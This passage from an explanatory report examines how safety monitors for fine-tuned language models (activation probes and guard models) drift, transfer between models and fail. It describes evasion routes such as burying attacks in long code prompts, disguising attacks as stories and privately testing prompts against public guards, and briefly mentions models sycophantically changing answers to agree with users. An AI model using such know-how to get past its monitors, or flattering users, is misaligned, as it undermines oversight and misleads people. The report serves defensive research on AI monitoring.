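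The monitors mostly seem to have missed harmful prompts rather than raised too many alarms. With their old thresholds, some probes were right only 33% or 34% of the time, although they still ranked the prompts well. A probe that never raises an alarm would score about the same, because 100 of the 300 test prompts were harmless. An operator who watched only for many false alarms would have overlooked this problem.

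The ranking probably survived because it depended little on safety training. Probes fitted to three pretrained-only models separated the same kinds of prompt almost as well (0.907 to 0.944) as probes fitted to their chat versions (0.946 to 0.976). This would help explain why copies that no longer refuse harmful prompts still recognise them, as *DataShield* (2026) also reports.

Lee and colleagues then reset each threshold using only harmless prompts, which an operator can collect from everyday use. They ran 100 harmless prompts through the damaged copy and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of their scores, so that about 5% of harmless prompts would trigger an alarm. Accuracy on the remaining prompts ranged from 45% to 97%. It rose in many tests but fell in some, including 4 of the 12 on Llama-3.1-8B.

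A stricter test on Llama used new prompts for training, calibration and scoring. Resetting the probe's threshold raised balanced accuracy (the average of the share of harmful prompts flagged and the share of harmless prompts passed) from 60.2% to 71.3%. The probe still flagged 4% to 9% of harmless prompts, so it must have caught only about half of the harmful ones. On a copy trained on harmless data, resetting the threshold lowered balanced accuracy by 0.5 to 6.3 points. An operator should therefore check whether the old threshold has failed before replacing it.

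### Requests that only sound dangerous

A probe can also fail when the copy stays the same but the prompts change. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts. The same threshold caught only 19% to 34% of the prompts labelled toxic in OR-Bench.

Tsatsos compared the probes with a classifier that sees only short runs of letters from the prompt, to check whether the probes were detecting anything beyond alarming words. On XSTest, the text classifier had an AUC of 0.728, well below the probes' 0.878 to 0.931. On OR-Bench, the text classifier scored 0.640, and the probes ranged from 0.669 for Llama, which was barely better, to 0.840.

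OR-Bench also has 1,319 harmless prompts that sound harmful. The probes flagged 29% to 42% of these prompts at the default threshold, compared with at most 3% of ordinary instructions. A hospital would probably get many such prompts, because doctors ask about overdoses, poisons and self-harm as part of their work. If it got 500 a day, the probes would raise 145 to 210 false alarms daily at these rates.

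When Tsatsos moved the probes to the distilled models, the probes flagged 38% to 68% of the same harmless prompts. Their AUC on OR-Bench had hardly changed, so the scores had shifted here too, although nobody had trained these models on harmful data.

### Moving a probe to an unrelated model

A probe made for one model can't run directly on another with a different number of activations, as might happen when an organisation changes supplier. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, avoid this by describing each prompt by its relation to a fixed set of examples, called anchors. Both models process the same 300 to 600 anchors. The probe then reads the angle between the prompt's activations u and each anchor's activations v:

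angle = arccos(u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖))

With 300 anchors, every prompt becomes a list of 300 angles, whatever the size of the model. On average, probes moved this way kept at least 85% of their AUC above chance. Keeping 85% would take a probe from an AUC of 0.90 to 0.84, since chance is 0.50. Some kept less, such as the probes that predicted the correct answer on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Their AUC fell from 0.891 to 0.725.

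The following month, Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, reported better results with a rotation. They ran 600 ordinary sentences through both models, found the rotation that best lined up the two sets of activations, and applied it to the probe. They tested all 30 pairings of six models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. On three tasks where the answer depends only on the prompt, such as whether a request is unsafe, the best probes kept 94% to 99.5% of their AUC above chance. In their own comparison, the rotation beat Bakker and Louizos's method by 0.11 with one kind of probe and 0.19 with another.

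Probes transferred less well when they had to predict what the new model would do. When the task was to predict whether a model would change its answer to agree with the user, the AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.71, partly because different models give in on different prompts. Similarly, a probe that detects dangerous requests may carry over to a copy, but there is less reason to expect this of a probe that predicts the copy's own misbehaviour.

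Alpman and Altun also found that a threshold set on one dataset can raise many more false alarms on another. With the moved probe, a threshold set to flag 5% of the harmless prompts in a prompt-injection dataset flagged 31% of XSTest's safe prompts. A probe trained on the new model flagged 27%, so moving the probe wasn't the main cause. After they reset the threshold on XSTest's safe prompts, false alarms fell to about 5%, and the moved probe caught 81.1% of unsafe prompts, compared with 86.0% for the new model's own probe.

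Moving a probe saves less work than those figures suggest. Depending on the task, a moved probe was about as good as one trained from scratch on 4 to 57 labelled examples. Alpman and Altun recommend retraining whenever the original texts are still available, and moving the probe when privacy rules or a supplier's restrictions prevent that. They didn't test medical or legal prompts.

### Google's probes for Gemini

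Google uses probes in its public Gemini services to help detect misuse. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe the problems they met while building probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They tested how well probes work on new kinds of prompt, but not whether a probe carries over from one Gemini version to the next.

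The worst failure came on very long prompts, mostly computer code, where a linear probe trained on short prompts missed 99% of hidden attacks. The probe averages its score over all tokens, so the harmless text outweighs the attack. If 1,000 tokens score +5 and 99,000 score −1, the average is −0.94, which looks harmless. A better design averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. It missed only 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of long harmless prompts.

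The best results came from combining a probe with a language model that reads the prompt. The probe decides the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones, about 8% of prompts, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty in this comparison was large. An organisation with a guard model could use the same arrangement to avoid running the guard on every request.

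Both monitors missed more attacks when another model disguised them as stories. The team's chosen probe missed 42% of the disguised attacks and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%, compared with about 9% of plain attacks for each. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't greatly reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

### When the guard itself is fine-tuned

A guard model avoids the problem of shifting activations as long as nobody changes the guard. But a hospital might want to fine-tune its guard on clinical text so that it stops flagging ordinary questions about drugs. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, fine-tuned three guards on 2,000 harmless Alpaca examples to see how fine-tuning might affect them.

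After harmless training, the attack success rate for WildGuard, a guard with 7 billion parameters, rose from 9.2% to 17.1% on average across four benchmarks, and from 14% to 27% on AdvBench alone. Llama Guard classified the outcomes, and the figures seem to measure how often WildGuard produced harmful output rather than how often it wrongly labelled a prompt safe. They are therefore evidence that the training damaged the guard, but they don't directly measure how many attacks it would let through.

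The paper's most dramatic result is less convincing. Granite Guardian, a 2-billion-parameter guard from IBM, went from refusing 85% of harmful prompts to refusing none, and all its answers became unclear. The test used only 20 prompts and judged the answers by keywords. Several measurements of the guard's activations were also exactly zero after training, including the distance between harmful and harmless prompts. That would happen if the training run had broken the model altogether, which a customer would notice quickly. Llama Guard's refusals rose from 5% to 15% in the same test, so not every guard was damaged this way.

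Hossain, Puppala and colleagues also tried a protective form of training that penalises changes to the guard's activations on a set of safety prompts, mainly in the directions that separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. The attack success rate against WildGuard fell to 3.6%, below where it started, and Granite Guardian's refusal rate recovered to 75%. None of the three guards was trained on medical or legal text, so the hospital would still have to test its own version.

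### One monitor for every copy

A shared guard model is useful because it doesn't have to change when a copy does. If fine-tuning makes the hospital's copy comply with requests to forge prescriptions, an unchanged guard can still detect those requests. The guard's developer can also fix a weakness once and send the same guard to everyone, whereas weight patches have to suit each copy.

Some failures caused by fine-tuning are hard for a monitor to detect. With conditional misalignment, only the answer is dangerous, so a monitor that checks only requests will miss it. One that checks answers would need enough medical knowledge to detect a bad dose. Privacy violations are even harder to detect, because whether a patient's history may be shared depends on the recipient, and the operator must give the monitor that information. A monitor trained on general chat probably had few examples of either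 problem in its training data.

Organisations that use the same guard share its weaknesses, so one prompt can get past it at all of them. Several guards are publicly available, including the three that Hossain, Puppala and colleagues tested, so an attacker can test prompts on them in private.

Each copy's own refusals still matter because the guard can miss attacks. Suppose the guard misses 10% of attacks and the hospital's copy would answer 30% of them. If the two fail independently, 3% of attacks succeed. If the copy has stopped refusing altogether, 10% succeed. In practice, the failures are unlikely to be independent, since a request disguised as a story may get past both.

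A shared monitor, like a patch, protects only the organisations that install it, and someone who fine-tunes a copy to remove its refusals can run that copy without the monitor.

For organisations that do cooperate, an unmodified guard is a better shared layer than a single frozen probe, because fine-tuning a copy can't move the guard's threshold. The hospital could add a probe to reduce the cost, provided it checks the probe after every round of fine-tuning. It should set both thresholds on its own harmless prompts, including the alarming questions doctors really ask. It also needs harmful requests from its own field to measure how many attacks each monitor misses, because harmless prompts can only be used to measure false alarms.
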